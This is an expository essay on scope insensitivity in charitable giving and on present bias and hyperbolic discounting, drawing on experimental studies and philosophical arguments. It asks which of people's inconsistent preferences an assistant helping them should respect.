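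In some experiments, giving falls as the number of people in need rises. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, showed Swedish students a photograph and description of Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl, or Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, or both. Students who saw one child said they would give 37.7 Swedish crowns on average, and students who saw both said 26.3. With real money, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5, a difference that is statistically significant only if you test for a fall and ignore the possibility of a rise.

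In another experiment, students offered 31.8 crowns for one child, 25.9 for two unrelated children and 20.0 for eight. When the same eight appeared in one photograph as a family, the students offered 32.1. Presenting the children as a family removed the decline, but students still offered about as much for eight children as for one.

Giving less as the number of children rises would be hard to defend as a value. Diminishing returns could explain why people give less than eight times as much to eight children as to one, but not why they give less to eight than to one. Västfjäll and colleagues found that the drop in donations was not accounted for by a belief that money achieves less when spread over more children, although students did rate their gift as slightly less likely to make a real difference when there were two children.

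The fade itself is doubtful, though. It is one of several findings about the *identified-victim effect*, the tendency to give more to a particular person than to people described only by statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, let people donate up to $5 of their pay from another study, and they gave far more to Rokia than when shown figures about millions of hungry Africans. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found no effect. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier collection of experiments and put the average effect at practically zero.

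Kogut and Ritov's *The "identified victim" effect* reported that a name and a picture raise donations mainly when there is just one victim. Researchers later repeated one of their experiments with 1,835 Americans, who read that a drug costing $500,000 would save either one sick child or eight. Participants said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Neither the number of children nor the names and pictures made a detectable difference to the amount. This counts against compassion fade, but it is a clear case of scope insensitivity, because the same $500,000 would have saved eight times as many children.

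### When people do respond to the number

The bird survey is not typical of its field. Richard Carson, an economist who specialises in such surveys, reviewed the tests in 1997 and found that most of them detected a response to scope, with people offering to pay more for a larger amount of the good.

The argument then moved to how much more people must be willing to pay to count as sensitive to the number affected. In one survey by Carson and Robert Mitchell, people would pay $3.78 to remove a risk from chlorinated drinking water of 0.004 deaths a year per 1,000 people, and $15.23 to remove a risk of 2.43, which is about 600 times as large. This passes a test of whether the answer changes at all. Yudkowsky cites the same figures as an example of insensitivity, and the increase in payment is indeed small relative to the increase in risk. If payment grows as a fixed power of the risk, the power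 here is about 0.22, so doubling the deaths prevented adds only 16% to what people would pay.

A panel of economists that advised the US government in 1993 wanted surveys to show an adequate response to scope, but gave no figure for what counted as adequate. Such a figure would be hard to derive, since a person may reasonably care less about the second clean lake than the first. The economist Peter Diamond proposed a test that avoids this problem. Researchers ask one group what they would pay to clean lake A. They tell a second group that they have already paid for lake A, and ask what they would add for lake B. The two amounts should sum to roughly what a third group would pay for both, however fast people's interest in additional lakes declines. When Desvousges and colleagues ran a test of this kind on river and lake quality, the separate amounts added up to more than people would pay for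 the improvements together, which diminishing returns alone can't explain.

People's sensitivity to the number affected depends heavily on how the question presents it. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an experiment on how large people think different wars are. When the question gave deaths per war, perceived size grew as the 0.32 power of the death toll, so nine times the deaths seemed only about twice as bad. When it gave deaths per day, the power was 0.99, almost exactly proportional. The change in wording presumably didn't change how much people cared about the deaths.

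Seeing the options side by side also helps. Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, reports that when Kogut and Ritov asked people to choose between donating to one sick child and donating to the other seven in the group, 69% chose the seven. He also reports a study in which students rated their support for an airport-safety measure. Those told it would save 98% of 150 lives supported it more than those told it would save 150 lives. Even saving 85% of 150 lives, or about 128 people, got more support than saving 150. It is hard to believe that anyone who saw both versions would prefer the one that saved 22 fewer people.

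The likely explanation is that 150 lives is hard to judge by itself, whereas 98% is obviously close to the best possible. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, ran ten studies with 9,187 people and similarly found that the proportion rescued was the easiest feature to evaluate when people saw a single project. This is a reason to trust the side-by-side answer more, because the comparison gives people a sense of whether the number is large, which they lacked before.

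But comparison does not always remove the pattern. In *Scope Insensitivity* (2015), Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues showed 41 people three graphs of how a charity's spending might depend on the number of hungry people. About three quarters chose the straight line, where every extra person adds the same amount. The same people then chose between feeding 102 out of 115 starving people and 105 out of 247. About two thirds of those who answered chose the first project, which feeds three fewer people. The difference is small, so a slight preference for high percentages could produce this result. Still, they could see both numbers, and most had just endorsed a rule that favours feeding 105.

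People who care about a cause may also be less affected by the proportion helped. In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013) asked students to help rebuild 450 nesting platforms for wood storks after a hurricane. Students who did not call themselves environmentalists offered $14.46 on average when the population was 1,100 birds and $9.49 when it was 25,000. Environmentalists offered about the same in both cases, $18.08 and $19.00. If weighting by proportion were part of valuing storks, we might expect it to be clearest in the people who value storks most.

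### What does the $80 mean?

The simplest explanation of the bird survey is that people fail to multiply their concern by the number of birds. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi said he would risk his life for one suffering man, but was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million". On this account, people asked about 200,000 birds picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and how they feel about that picture determines how much they offer to pay. If they care about each bird, their answer is an error by their own standards.

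Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about rationality and AI on LessWrong, doubts that arithmetic is the trouble. The brain has no difficulty multiplying by eight in other situations, and the flattening starts at two. He thinks it more likely that our feelings were never trying to multiply. (Others reply that the mind's native sense of number is only approximate, so a rough shortcut may still be involved.)

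A rival explanation is that people are buying moral satisfaction. They pay until they feel they have done their duty, and the amount this takes depends on their income and personality, not on the number of birds. If so, $80 is the correct price for that satisfaction, but it doesn't measure how much they value the birds.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade suggested that people use dollars in these surveys to express an attitude, much as they might give a film four stars. On this view, the $80 reflects how upsetting people find drowning birds, and the respondent hasn't made a mistake. A system that read the answer as the value of 2,000 birds would be mistaking a rating for a price.

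One reader of Yudkowsky's essay offered a more ordinary defence. Suppose you would pay $100 to save ten swans. At the same rate, saving 100,000 swans would cost you a million dollars, which you don't have. You might instead decide that $50 from each of a tenth of the population would be enough, and give $50. Your gift then depends on what you think a fair share is. Limited budgets explain why nobody offers $8,000 to save 200,000 birds, but not why people who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would pay only $8 more to save a hundred times as many. The idea of a fair share does explain this, at least for people who think of protecting birds from the ponds as a single job that everyone should chip in for.

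Finally, people may really value birds, but each one less than the one before.

When an AI assistant handles a donation of fixed size, these readings mostly lead to the same choice. A donor who values each additional bird less still prefers saving 200,000 birds to saving 2,000, as does one who forgot to multiply, and one who gave a fair share presumably wants it to do a lot of good. The exception is a donor whose good feeling depends on helping a particular bird or child, who would lose something if the money went elsewhere. The readings differ much more on how large the donation should be, and a mistake by the assistant about the amount would cost the donor most.

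### Multiply or divide?

Yudkowsky thinks people should correct their feelings by multiplying. He wants to save as many lives as possible, and any decision method that doesn't add up the lives will sometimes save fewer for the same money.

In an example from Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, two medical treatments each need a $10 million grant. One would cut annual deaths from a disease from 15,000 to 5,000, and the other would cut deaths from a different disease from 290,000 to 270,000. The first feels more worthwhile because it saves two thirds of the victims, while the second saves only 7%. But choosing the first means that 10,000 more people die each year, and it would be strange to say that their lives count for less because so many others have the same disease.

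This argument is persuasive if the donor's aim is to save lives. It gives someone who was paying for a good feeling no reason to adopt that aim. Small and colleagues call it normative to value lives equally, but only "from a utilitarian perspective", and utilitarianism is a moral theory, not a description of what donors want.

The first of Wei Dai's two replies is that boredom follows the same pattern as scope insensitivity. You might pay $10 to see a film once, but you wouldn't pay $1,000 to see it a hundred times, and nobody thinks this is a mistake. So valuing each additional unit less is not enough to show that someone has made an error.

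Wei Dai acknowledges that the two cases differ. We value a film only because we enjoy it, so we have no reason to want more once the enjoyment runs out, but a stranger's life matters to the stranger whether or not the donor enjoys saving it. His comparison still rules out the common argument that strangers' lives must be valuable because it feels good to save them. Watching films feels good too, so the same argument would make films valuable apart from our enjoyment. A donor who wants to multiply the value of saving one life by the number of lives needs a different reason, such as that the strangers don't want to die.

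The second reply is that people can also become consistent by caring less about each individual. Suppose Maria would pay $50 to save one stranger and $200 to save 10,000. If one stranger is worth $50 to her, she should pay $500,000 to save the group. If the group is worth $200 to her, each stranger is worth two cents, and she should no longer pay $50 to save one. Either correction makes her consistent. Wei Dai noticed that he had made the second one himself. His concern for humanity as a whole was limited, so he concluded that it was crazy to care much about random individuals, and he lost interest in news stories about them.

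He may not be unusual. Small and colleagues taught people about the gap between what they give to identified victims and what they give to statistical ones. The lesson reduced gifts to identified victims without increasing gifts to statistical ones, so total giving fell. Asking people to do some calculations before donating had a similar effect. Given the failed replication of the basic effect, we shouldn't rely heavily on these results, but they suggest that people who notice the inconsistency won't necessarily resolve it by giving more.

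The usual answer to dividing appeals to second-order desires. One participant in a later discussion admitted that most of the time he doesn't want to help strangers, but he *wants to want to*. He found no similar wish to care less. If Maria is like him, she has a reason to go by her $50 and treat her $200 as a lapse.

This seems right for people who do have that wish, and it applies the endorsement test. It shares the test's weakness, since admitting to caring about strangers looks better than admitting to indifference. Wanting to care more than $200 worth about 10,000 people also doesn't commit Maria to $500,000. She might think about it and settle on $2,000.

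Another answer is that our sympathies developed in groups of at most a few hundred people, so we should trust them for small numbers and extend them to large ones. Anyone who gives this answer needs a further reason not to extend our hostility as well, since those groups also tended to be hostile to their neighbours.

### Can diminishing returns explain it?

Maria could try to defend both of her answers by saying that lives have diminishing value, so that the ten-thousandth stranger is worth less to her than the first. Economists accept this kind of preference for almost everything else.

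To test this, suppose that the value of the world is the square root of the number of people alive. These are steep diminishing returns, since doubling the value takes four times as many people. With eight billion people alive, the total is about 89,443. Then

saving 1 person adds √8,000,000,001 − √8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000559

saving 100 people adds √8,000,000,100 − √8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000559

Saving 100 people is worth 99.9999997 times as much as saving one. The curve bends a great deal between one person and eight billion, but a hundred people are such a tiny part of it that their stretch is practically straight. The same goes for 10,000 people, who are worth 9,999.997 times as much as one. If one stranger is worth $50 to Maria, the group is still worth $499,999.84, or as much of that as she can afford. (Some people propose that value has an upper limit, which makes a difference mainly for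 vast numbers at tiny odds.)

So diminishing returns on the number of people alive can't produce the survey pattern. It can arise if Maria places a value on the lives *she* saves, counting up from zero. If that value grows with the square root of the number saved, she would pay $5,000 to save all 10,000 people, 100 times what she would pay to save one. For her to pay only $200, the value would have to grow with roughly the 0.15 power of the number.

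This is a possible value. People care about their own achievements, and Maria can consistently care about her record as a rescuer. But this has consequences she may not like. Suppose she goes by the square root and saved 100 people last year. Saving a stranger today adds only √101 − √100, or about 0.05, so he is worth $2.50 to her instead of $50, because she has already saved people he has never met. She could restart the count every January, but then she would value rescues early in the year more than later ones. And if she values only her own rescues, she has no reason to be pleased when someone else's vaccine saves a million children.

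Most donors would probably be pleased about the vaccine, which suggests that they don't only value their own rescues. An assistant could ask donors about cases like this. If Maria says she would be just as happy for someone else to save the 10,000, diminishing returns are a poor explanation of her $200, and it becomes more likely that she was inattentive to the number or had a fair share in mind.

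Diminishing returns are more plausible when the whole population is small or when the group matters as a group. Four hundred and fifty nesting platforms might save a colony of 1,100 storks from extinction but make little difference to a colony of 25,000. Dickert and colleagues accept that favouring high proportions can make sense if the goal is to save an entire group. They add that large losses can be disproportionately worse because they threaten the survival of a community. Each life would then count for more as the danger grew.

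### Philosophers who refuse to add

Multiplying by the number of people affected assumes that harms to different people can be added together, which some philosophers deny. John Taurek argued in 1977 that we cannot meaningfully add the value of saving one life to the value of saving another. If you can rescue either one stranger or fifty, each of the fifty stands to lose one life, just as the one does, and no one stands to suffer fifty deaths. Taurek would therefore have you flip a coin to give everyone the same chance.

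T. M. Scanlon's position is less extreme. In his best-known example, electrical equipment has fallen on the arm of Jones, who works in the transmitter room of a television station, and is giving him painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, however many viewers there are, because we should compare his complaint with each viewer's separately, and no single viewer would lose anything as serious. When the harms are equal, though, Scanlon lets numbers break the tie, and would save two lives instead of one.

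On the other side, Yudkowsky argued in a much-debated example that it would be better for one person to suffer fifty years of torture than for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. One argument for this proceeds in small steps. Sparing a million people forty-nine years of torture seems better than sparing one person fifty. Sparing a vastly larger number forty-eight years seems better again, and so on down through broken legs and stubbed toes to the speck. Anyone who thinks that no number of specks could outweigh the torture has to reject one of these steps, and none of them looks wrong. Followers of Scanlon can answer that only harms of similar size can be weighed against each other, so each step may be right even though the conclusion is wrong. This answer requires rejecting transitivity, which many people will find harder than rejecting the intuition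 about Jones.

None of this helps defend the survey answers. Scanlon's limits apply when a large harm to one person competes with small harms to many, but in the refugee camps and the medical grants everyone faces the same harm. Taurek's view covers equal harms, but under it each person gets the same consideration no matter how many others are in danger, while in the surveys each person gets less as the group grows. A follower of Taurek would also have flipped a coin between the one sick child and the other seven, whereas most of Kogut and Ritov's participants chose the seven. An objection to adding up lives can't explain why Dickert's participants passed over the project that would feed 105 people, since most of them had just chosen the straight line.

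## Is heavy weight on the present a mistake?

Nobody in the bird survey contradicted themselves, but people who give extra weight to the present often do, like the sleeper with the alarm.

The psychologist George Ainslie found a similar pattern with money in the early 1980s. Many people would rather have $50 now than $100 in six months, but would rather have $100 in nine months than $50 in three (Said, 2018, *Hyperbolic discounting*). Both choices offer an extra $50 for waiting six months longer. If Ainslie had offered the second choice again three months later, it would have been identical to the first, and these people would presumably have taken the $50 they had turned down.

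### Three discount formulas

A discount formula gives the weight a person puts on a reward at a delay of t, compared with the same reward now:

- exponential: γ^t
- hyperbolic: 1/(1 + kt)
- β-δ: 1 if t = 0, and βδ^t if t is more than 0

The first two are the formulas from the alarm example. The hyperbolic weight falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly. The β-δ formula multiplies the weight of everything that isn't immediate by a single factor, β, and otherwise discounts exponentially. Economists like it because β alone captures the present bias, and β = 1 means there is none.

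This is what the three formulas make of Ainslie's choices, with t in months:

| Weights | $50 now | $100 in 6 months | $50 in 3 months | $100 in 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.85 | 50 | 37.7 | 30.7 | 23.2 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | 50 | 40.0 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| β-δ, β = 0.5, δ = 0.98 | 50 | 44.3 | 23.5 | 41.7 |

The exponential discounter takes the $50 both times. The other two take the $50 when it is immediate but wait for the $100 when the $50 is also delayed.

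Skalse and Abate give an example in which a reversal leaves someone with a loss. A person can buy a gym membership, which is worth −1 to them, then exercise, which is worth −16, and then enjoy the benefits, worth 30. They can also go home at either of the first two steps, which is worth 0. They discount hyperbolically with k = 1, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start, the whole plan is worth

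−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1

so they buy the membership. Now the exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, and the rest of the plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1

so they go home. They have paid for a membership and got nothing from it, although they knew all the numbers from the beginning.

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that only exponential discounting rules out reversals like this. Suppose someone's weights depend only on the delay, and call them d(0), d(1), d(2) and so on. Tomorrow, the rewards that now have weights d(1), d(2) and d(3) will have weights d(0), d(1) and d(2). The person is sure to rank them the same way only if the new weights are in the same proportions as the old ones. So each weight must be the same fraction, γ, of the one before it.

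Reversals can also go on indefinitely. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an agent who counts only the rewards in the current step and the next one. It can collect a prize once, and the prize grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on until the agent collects it. At every step the agent plans to collect the prize at the next step, so it never gets anything.

### Caring less about later, and changing one's mind

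Whether someone discounts exponentially doesn't settle whether they put too much weight on the present. Suppose Tom discounts exponentially and halves the weight on a reward for each day he has to wait. A reward next week counts for less than 1% of the same reward today. Tom never saves money or goes to the dentist, and he wouldn't buy the gym membership, because it is worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5 to him. He never changes his mind about these choices, so if we think he is making a mistake, it can't be because he is inconsistent.

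In a study by Berg and colleagues, 881 people chose between earlier and later payments. Those who chose inconsistently earned substantially more than those who chose consistently, because the latter tended to be consistently impatient. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman discuss the study in *Escaping Paternalism*, their book criticising the use of psychology to justify intervening in people's choices, and ask why anyone would single out inconsistency as the problem. Bryan Caplan quotes the passage in a 2020 post on Econlib.

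Caplan, also an economist, draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that predictably changing one's mind is a strong sign of irrationality, and that discounting something purely because it is in the future is irrational too, even for someone as consistent as Tom. One of his readers objected that discounting is sensible because he might die of a heart attack tomorrow. But that justifies discounting for uncertainty, and Caplan meant discounting that would remain if the future were certain.

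Ainslie's choices don't strictly show that anyone changed their mind, since people answered both questions at the same time. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- *Stationarity*: the way you rank two future payments today depends on the amounts and on the gap between the dates, but not on how far away both dates are.
- *Time invariance*: if someone asks you the same question on another day, with the same delays counted from that day, you give the same answer.
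- *Time consistency*: you go on ranking two payments the same way as their dates get closer.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Ainslie's subjects violated stationarity, but to predict that they would later reverse their choice, we also have to assume time invariance.

Violating stationarity isn't obviously a mistake. Suppose your rent is due this Friday. You would rather have £100 on Friday than £110 on Saturday, but in any other week you would wait the extra day. When Friday comes you still want the £100, so you haven't changed your mind. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none.

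Halevy tested all three properties on 117 first-year students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between $100 immediately and various amounts a week later, and also between $100 in four weeks and various amounts in five. Four weeks later they made the second choice again, now that the $100 was immediate.

About 48% of the students were time consistent. Of the 61 who weren't, 25 had given perfectly stationary answers at the start, so an experiment with only one session would have missed them. Another 15 students violated stationarity but stuck to their plans. Only three students fitted the textbook description of a present-biased person, who violates stationarity in favour of immediate money, satisfies time invariance and therefore reverses their earlier choice.

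Among the inconsistent students, 37 became less patient when the date arrived, which is not reliably more than half. Eighteen of the 37 had taken the immediate $100 at every price in at least one session. Halevy suggests that students like these may have been short of cash. Someone who needs money this week has a new reason to take it, and that isn't a failure of self-control. (Rizzo and Whitman cite this experiment as finding that only 10% of people were inconsistent. That is roughly the share who satisfied time invariance but not stationarity. About half the students were inconsistent.)

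### Present bias in money and in work

Money may be the wrong thing to test. You don't have to spend $100 on the day you get it, and you can often borrow if you need it sooner, so wanting it today is weak evidence of when you want to enjoy things. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, used boring work instead. Subjects transcribed rows of blurry Greek letters and played bits of Tetris over several weeks, and got $100 in the seventh week if they finished everything. In the first week they divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, when some of the work was due that day, they divided the tasks again.

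The 80 people in the main sample assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date, then cut this to 24.1 when the date arrived. Their estimated β was 0.89 for work and about 0.97 for money, which is close to no present bias. A person's β for money barely predicted their β for work, so an assistant that learned how patient its owner was from their financial choices could badly misjudge their patience about exercise.

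The true figure for work may be further from 1. Augenblick and colleagues picked one of each subject's divisions at random to count, so subjects couldn't be sure that any given choice would take effect. Reddinger (2025) found, in another experiment with dull tasks, far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was both immediate and certain, as it is for most of the temptations people complain about.

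In the fourth week, Augenblick and colleagues offered their subjects a way to commit to choices made in advance. In later weeks, each person would again divide some tasks in advance and then redivide them on the day, but they could now choose whether the advance division would probably be the one that counted. 59% took this commitment when it was free, but 91% turned it down when it cost 25 cents.

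The 59% figure is weak evidence by itself that people wanted help with self-control, because 80 people choosing at random could easily produce it. Stronger evidence is that those who chose to commit had earlier cut 3.6 tasks from the day's work, compared with 0.9 for those who didn't. The low price isn't very surprising, because each task took less than a minute, so the earlier and later choices differed by only two or three minutes of work on Greek letters.

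### The same curve with no waiting

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, looked for the hyperbolic pattern in problems that involve no delay. For example, they asked people how much they valued $50 that would shrink by 4% twelve times in a row and then be paid immediately. The right answer is $50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64, and anyone who gives a different answer can lose money. A preference for earlier rewards can't change the right answer, because every payment is immediate.

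In the problems without delays, people made errors that look like hyperbolic discounting. They valued the money too little when it shrank only a few times and too much when it shrank many times. Over real delays, people's implied yearly discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of waiting. The equivalent fall in the problems without delays was 4.8 points, 86% as much. People who put a low value on $40 shrunk six times also tended to put a low value on $40 in six months. Across all matching pairs of problems, the correlation between the two valuations was 0.34.

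In a further experiment, Enke and colleagues asked people how sure they were that their choices about delayed money reflected what they really wanted. As the delay grew from about a month to seven years, the implied yearly discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 among answers people doubted, but only by a factor of 2 among answers they were sure of. The pattern also got stronger when the experimenters wrote the delays or amounts as arithmetic problems that people had to solve under time pressure.

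Much of the hyperbolic discounting curve therefore seems to come from errors in calculation. This passes the revision test better than most supposed biases do. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

But we shouldn't conclude that present bias is only bad arithmetic. Enke and colleagues studied the curve over months and years, and most of the choices their participants made about delayed money were hypothetical. They also found that their explanation doesn't undermine experiments that detect present bias by moving both rewards into the future by the same amount. Bad arithmetic doesn't explain the sleeper, who isn't calculating anything, and it probably doesn't explain why Augenblick's subjects cut their work. They had done the tasks before,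 and on the day they wanted to do fewer of them.

### Seeing the future dimly

Another possibility is that people care about the future as much as the present but can't see it as clearly. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) compare this to a driver who notices a pothole, thinks it is small, and realises too late that it is large. We would say that the driver misjudged the pothole's size, not that the driver didn't care about a bump in the future.

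In their model, a perfectly patient person imagines a future reward and gets a noisy impression, s, of how good it will be. The noise is larger for more distant rewards. The person also knows the average value, μ, of rewards of this kind. If the impression is mostly noise, it makes sense to stay close to the average, so the person's best estimate is

μ + (s − μ)/(1 + αt)

where α measures how quickly the noise grows compared with how much such rewards really vary. If the average is zero, this becomes s/(1 + αt), which is exactly the hyperbolic formula. With α = 0.1 per day, a reward worth 10 that is ten days away will seem to be worth about 5. The person has no preference for earlier rewards, and is making the best possible use of poor information.

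If the average isn't zero, the model could be tested against real discounting, because discounting shrinks the value of a distant reward towards zero, while poor foresight moves the estimate of it towards the average. If poor foresight is the cause, a party that will be duller than most should look better from a distance than it will turn out to be.

Experiments with monkeys provide some support for this kind of explanation. In an abstract computer task, the monkeys behaved as if a reward lost 10% of its value every second. When the same monkeys did a task with the same timing that resembled looking for food, they hardly discounted at all. It seems more likely that they didn't understand the abstract task than that their patience changed with what was on the screen.

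Gabaix and Laibson conclude that this kind of discounting is no evidence of what people really want, since it would disappear if they were fully informed. People in the model do reverse their choices, but only because their impressions become more accurate as the rewards get closer. This isn't time inconsistency in the strict sense, since they have learned something new. They would also turn down any offer to commit themselves in advance, because they expect to know more later. An assistant should tell such a person more about the future and then let them choose when the time comes.

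The model doesn't fit everyone. In Augenblick's study, the subjects who had cut their work the most were the most likely to accept the commitment, but people who only lacked foresight would have refused it.

Rizzo and Whitman mention a third way the curve can arise without a special taste for the present, in which people misjudge lengths of time. A year is four times as long as three months, but it feels only 35% longer. If the felt length of a delay t grows like log(1 + kt), someone who discounts exponentially in felt time gives a delayed reward the weight e^(−log(1 + kt)), which is 1/(1 + kt). Caplan accepts the evidence but takes it as a further sign of irrationality. He seems right that misjudging how long a year is doesn't justify the resulting choices. But the misjudgment suggests that the error is in people's sense of time rather than in what they care about.

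### Rewards that may never arrive

Perhaps the best-known defence of hyperbolic discounting comes from the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou. An animal that stores food may lose it to a rival, and someone who promises you money may die or go bankrupt. If the risk of loss is constant, with a *hazard rate* λ, the reward still exists after time t with probability e^(−λt). Someone who cares only about how likely they are to get the reward should discount it exponentially, by this factor.

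But people rarely know the hazard rate. Sozou supposed that they consider many rates possible, with low ones more likely than high ones, and in particular that the probability density for λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The average rate is then k. To find the probability that the reward survives to time t, we average e^(−λt) over all the possible rates:

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

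The average is again the hyperbolic formula, although every curve in it is exponential. Said explains that if a deal has survived 80 months, the hazard is probably low, so the deal will probably survive to 100 months. The distant months matter only if the deal survives the early ones, so there is less reason to discount them.

Said concludes that hyperbolic discounting might be rational after all. That is true of the curve, but it doesn't follow that the reversals are rational too. Someone who finds that the reward still exists at time s has learned something about the hazard. High rates are now less likely, and the density for λ becomes proportional to

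e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λs) = e^(−λ(1 + ks)/k)

This has the same form as before, but the average rate has dropped from k to k/(1 + ks). The weight on a reward that is still t away is now

1/(1 + kt/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + t))

At the start, this reward was s + t away and had a weight of 1/(1 + k(s + t)). So the new weight is the old one multiplied by 1 + ks. Every remaining reward gets the same multiplier, so the person ranks them as before.

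We can check this with Ainslie's choices and k = 0.25. At the start, $50 in three months is worth 28.6 and $100 in nine months is worth 30.8, so the person plans to wait. After three months with no sign of trouble, k has fallen to 0.25/1.75, or about 0.14. The $100 is now six months away and is worth 100/(1 + 6 × 0.14), or about 54, which is more than 50, so the person waits as planned. To reverse, they would have to go back to k = 0.25, as if they had learned nothing in the last three months. The $100 would then be worth only 40.

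Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves more generally that someone who updates correctly on having survived will never want to change their plans, whatever the pattern of risk, as long as they discount time itself exponentially. If they don't, they will want to change their plans in some situations. Strotz's result therefore still holds when we add the risks of death and broken promises.

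Sozou's person violates stationarity and time invariance but not time consistency. This could describe some of the 15 students in Halevy's later experiment who violated stationarity and kept to their plans. A student might not trust the experimenters at first, but expect that if they do bring the money in week four, they will also bring it in week five. About half of the 15 gave answers that fit this explanation. The other half were less patient about the distant dates than about the near ones, perhaps because they expected to skip more classes towards the end of term.

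The risk of losing a later reward doesn't justify the sleeper's staying in bed. The morning's work was in no danger of disappearing overnight, and even if it had been, finding it still there at six would have been a reason to get up.

### Which self should win?

None of these accounts explains every case in which someone makes a plan, learns nothing new and then abandons it. Anyone who wants to help these people has to decide which of their choices to respect.

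The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed a *long-run criterion*, under which we judge how well someone is doing by setting β to 1 and leaving everything else unchanged. Suppose the gym member has β = 0.5 and δ = 1. At the start, the plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = 6. After they buy the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1, so they don't exercise. With β = 1, exercising is worth −16 + 30 = 14, so by this criterion they should exercise.

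One argument for calling this weight a mistake is that β affects a choice only when a cost or benefit is immediate. If the exercise is due on Thursday and the benefits come on Friday, the gym member gives the two days equal weight on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and counts Thursday double only once it arrives. It can seem fair to let the preference they hold on most days overrule the one they hold on Thursday.

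Rizzo and Whitman object that this sides with the earlier self without an argument. The person doesn't have to exercise on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, so it isn't surprising that on those days they favour exercising on Thursday. We could just as well say that the planner underrates Thursday's discomfort because it is far away. Counting the days on which the person favours exercising doesn't settle the question, just as a committee doesn't decide fairly who should wash the dishes if all the other members vote for the same person.

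Augenblick's subjects chose to commit themselves, but this doesn't settle the matter, because they chose a week before the work was due and so gave the planner's opinion again. Asking people afterwards is somewhat better, since by then they have felt both the exercise and its benefits. But memory has its own distortions, and by Saturday they may have forgotten how unpleasant Thursday was. The economist Arthur Pigou, whom Gabaix and Laibson quote, thought that past pleasures shrink with distance just as future ones do.

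A further difficulty for the long-run criterion is that some people reverse in the other direction. Rizzo and Whitman cite two experiments by Read and colleagues in which about as many people became more patient when the time came as became less patient. Augenblick and colleagues estimated that 56% of their subjects were present-biased about work, but 29% were biased the other way and took on more work on the day than they had planned. For this second group, setting β to 1 means telling them to do less now. Few advocates of the long-run criterion would want to say that to someone who is getting through their work early. Those who wouldn't are favoring patience, not the earlier plan, and they need to argue for patience.

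The long-run criterion also doesn't correct Tom's enormous δ-discounting. It corrects only β, and his β is already 1. Someone who thinks Tom needs help therefore needs a different reason for thinking so.

Encouraging exercise still seems reasonable in many ordinary cases. If the gym member complains on Thursday evening, is still sorry on Saturday, and keeps buying memberships, then several of their selves agree, including some who knew what the exercise was like. That agreement is a better reason for an assistant to encourage exercise than β being less than 1. The assistant has a much weaker reason when only the planner wants the exercise.

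### Nearness and later selves

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, distinguished caring less about a pain because it is further in the future from caring less because of who will feel it. In fifty years you may have few of the memories, plans and character traits you have now. Parfit thought it could be reasonable to care less about your future self to the extent that these ties are weaker.

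This might justify putting less into a pension, but it gives little support to present bias. In the earlier alarm example, the sleeper at six gave the work they would finish at nine only a quarter of its full weight, though at nine they would still have nearly all the same memories and plans. Hyperbolic discounting is steepest over the next few hours and days, when these ties hardly change, and flattest over decades, when they might. If weaker ties were the reason for discounting, we would expect people to treat today and tomorrow almost equally.

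Parfit described a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. If the older man is in some ways like another person to the boy, the boy may have no self-interested reason to stop. But he would then be doing serious harm to someone who can't object, and Parfit thought we could criticise that on moral grounds. An assistant that accepted this argument would have to give some weight to the older man's interests, however little the boy cared about them.

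Rizzo discussed the same idea in a comment on Caplan's post. If our later selves were completely separate people, he wrote, discounting would be rational and would measure how altruistic we are towards them. But he doubts that they are separate, or that treating them as partly separate is any better. He sees a self as a combination of memory, present experience and expectation that changes gradually as it learns, so he wouldn't expect anyone's attitude to the future to stay constant. On this view, people can change their minds without being irrational, but the view doesn't specify which changes count as learning.

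### Fixing the weights to the calendar

A hyperbolic discounter can avoid reversals without switching to exponential discounting. Strotz's result assumes that the weights depend on the delay, so they move forward as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter show that if you choose any set of weights today, attach them to calendar dates and keep using them, you will never change your plans.

Suppose the gym member buys the membership on Monday, is due to exercise on Tuesday and would enjoy the benefits on Wednesday. On Monday, the weights for the three days are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If the member keeps using these weights on Tuesday, the rest of the plan is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = +2, and they exercise.

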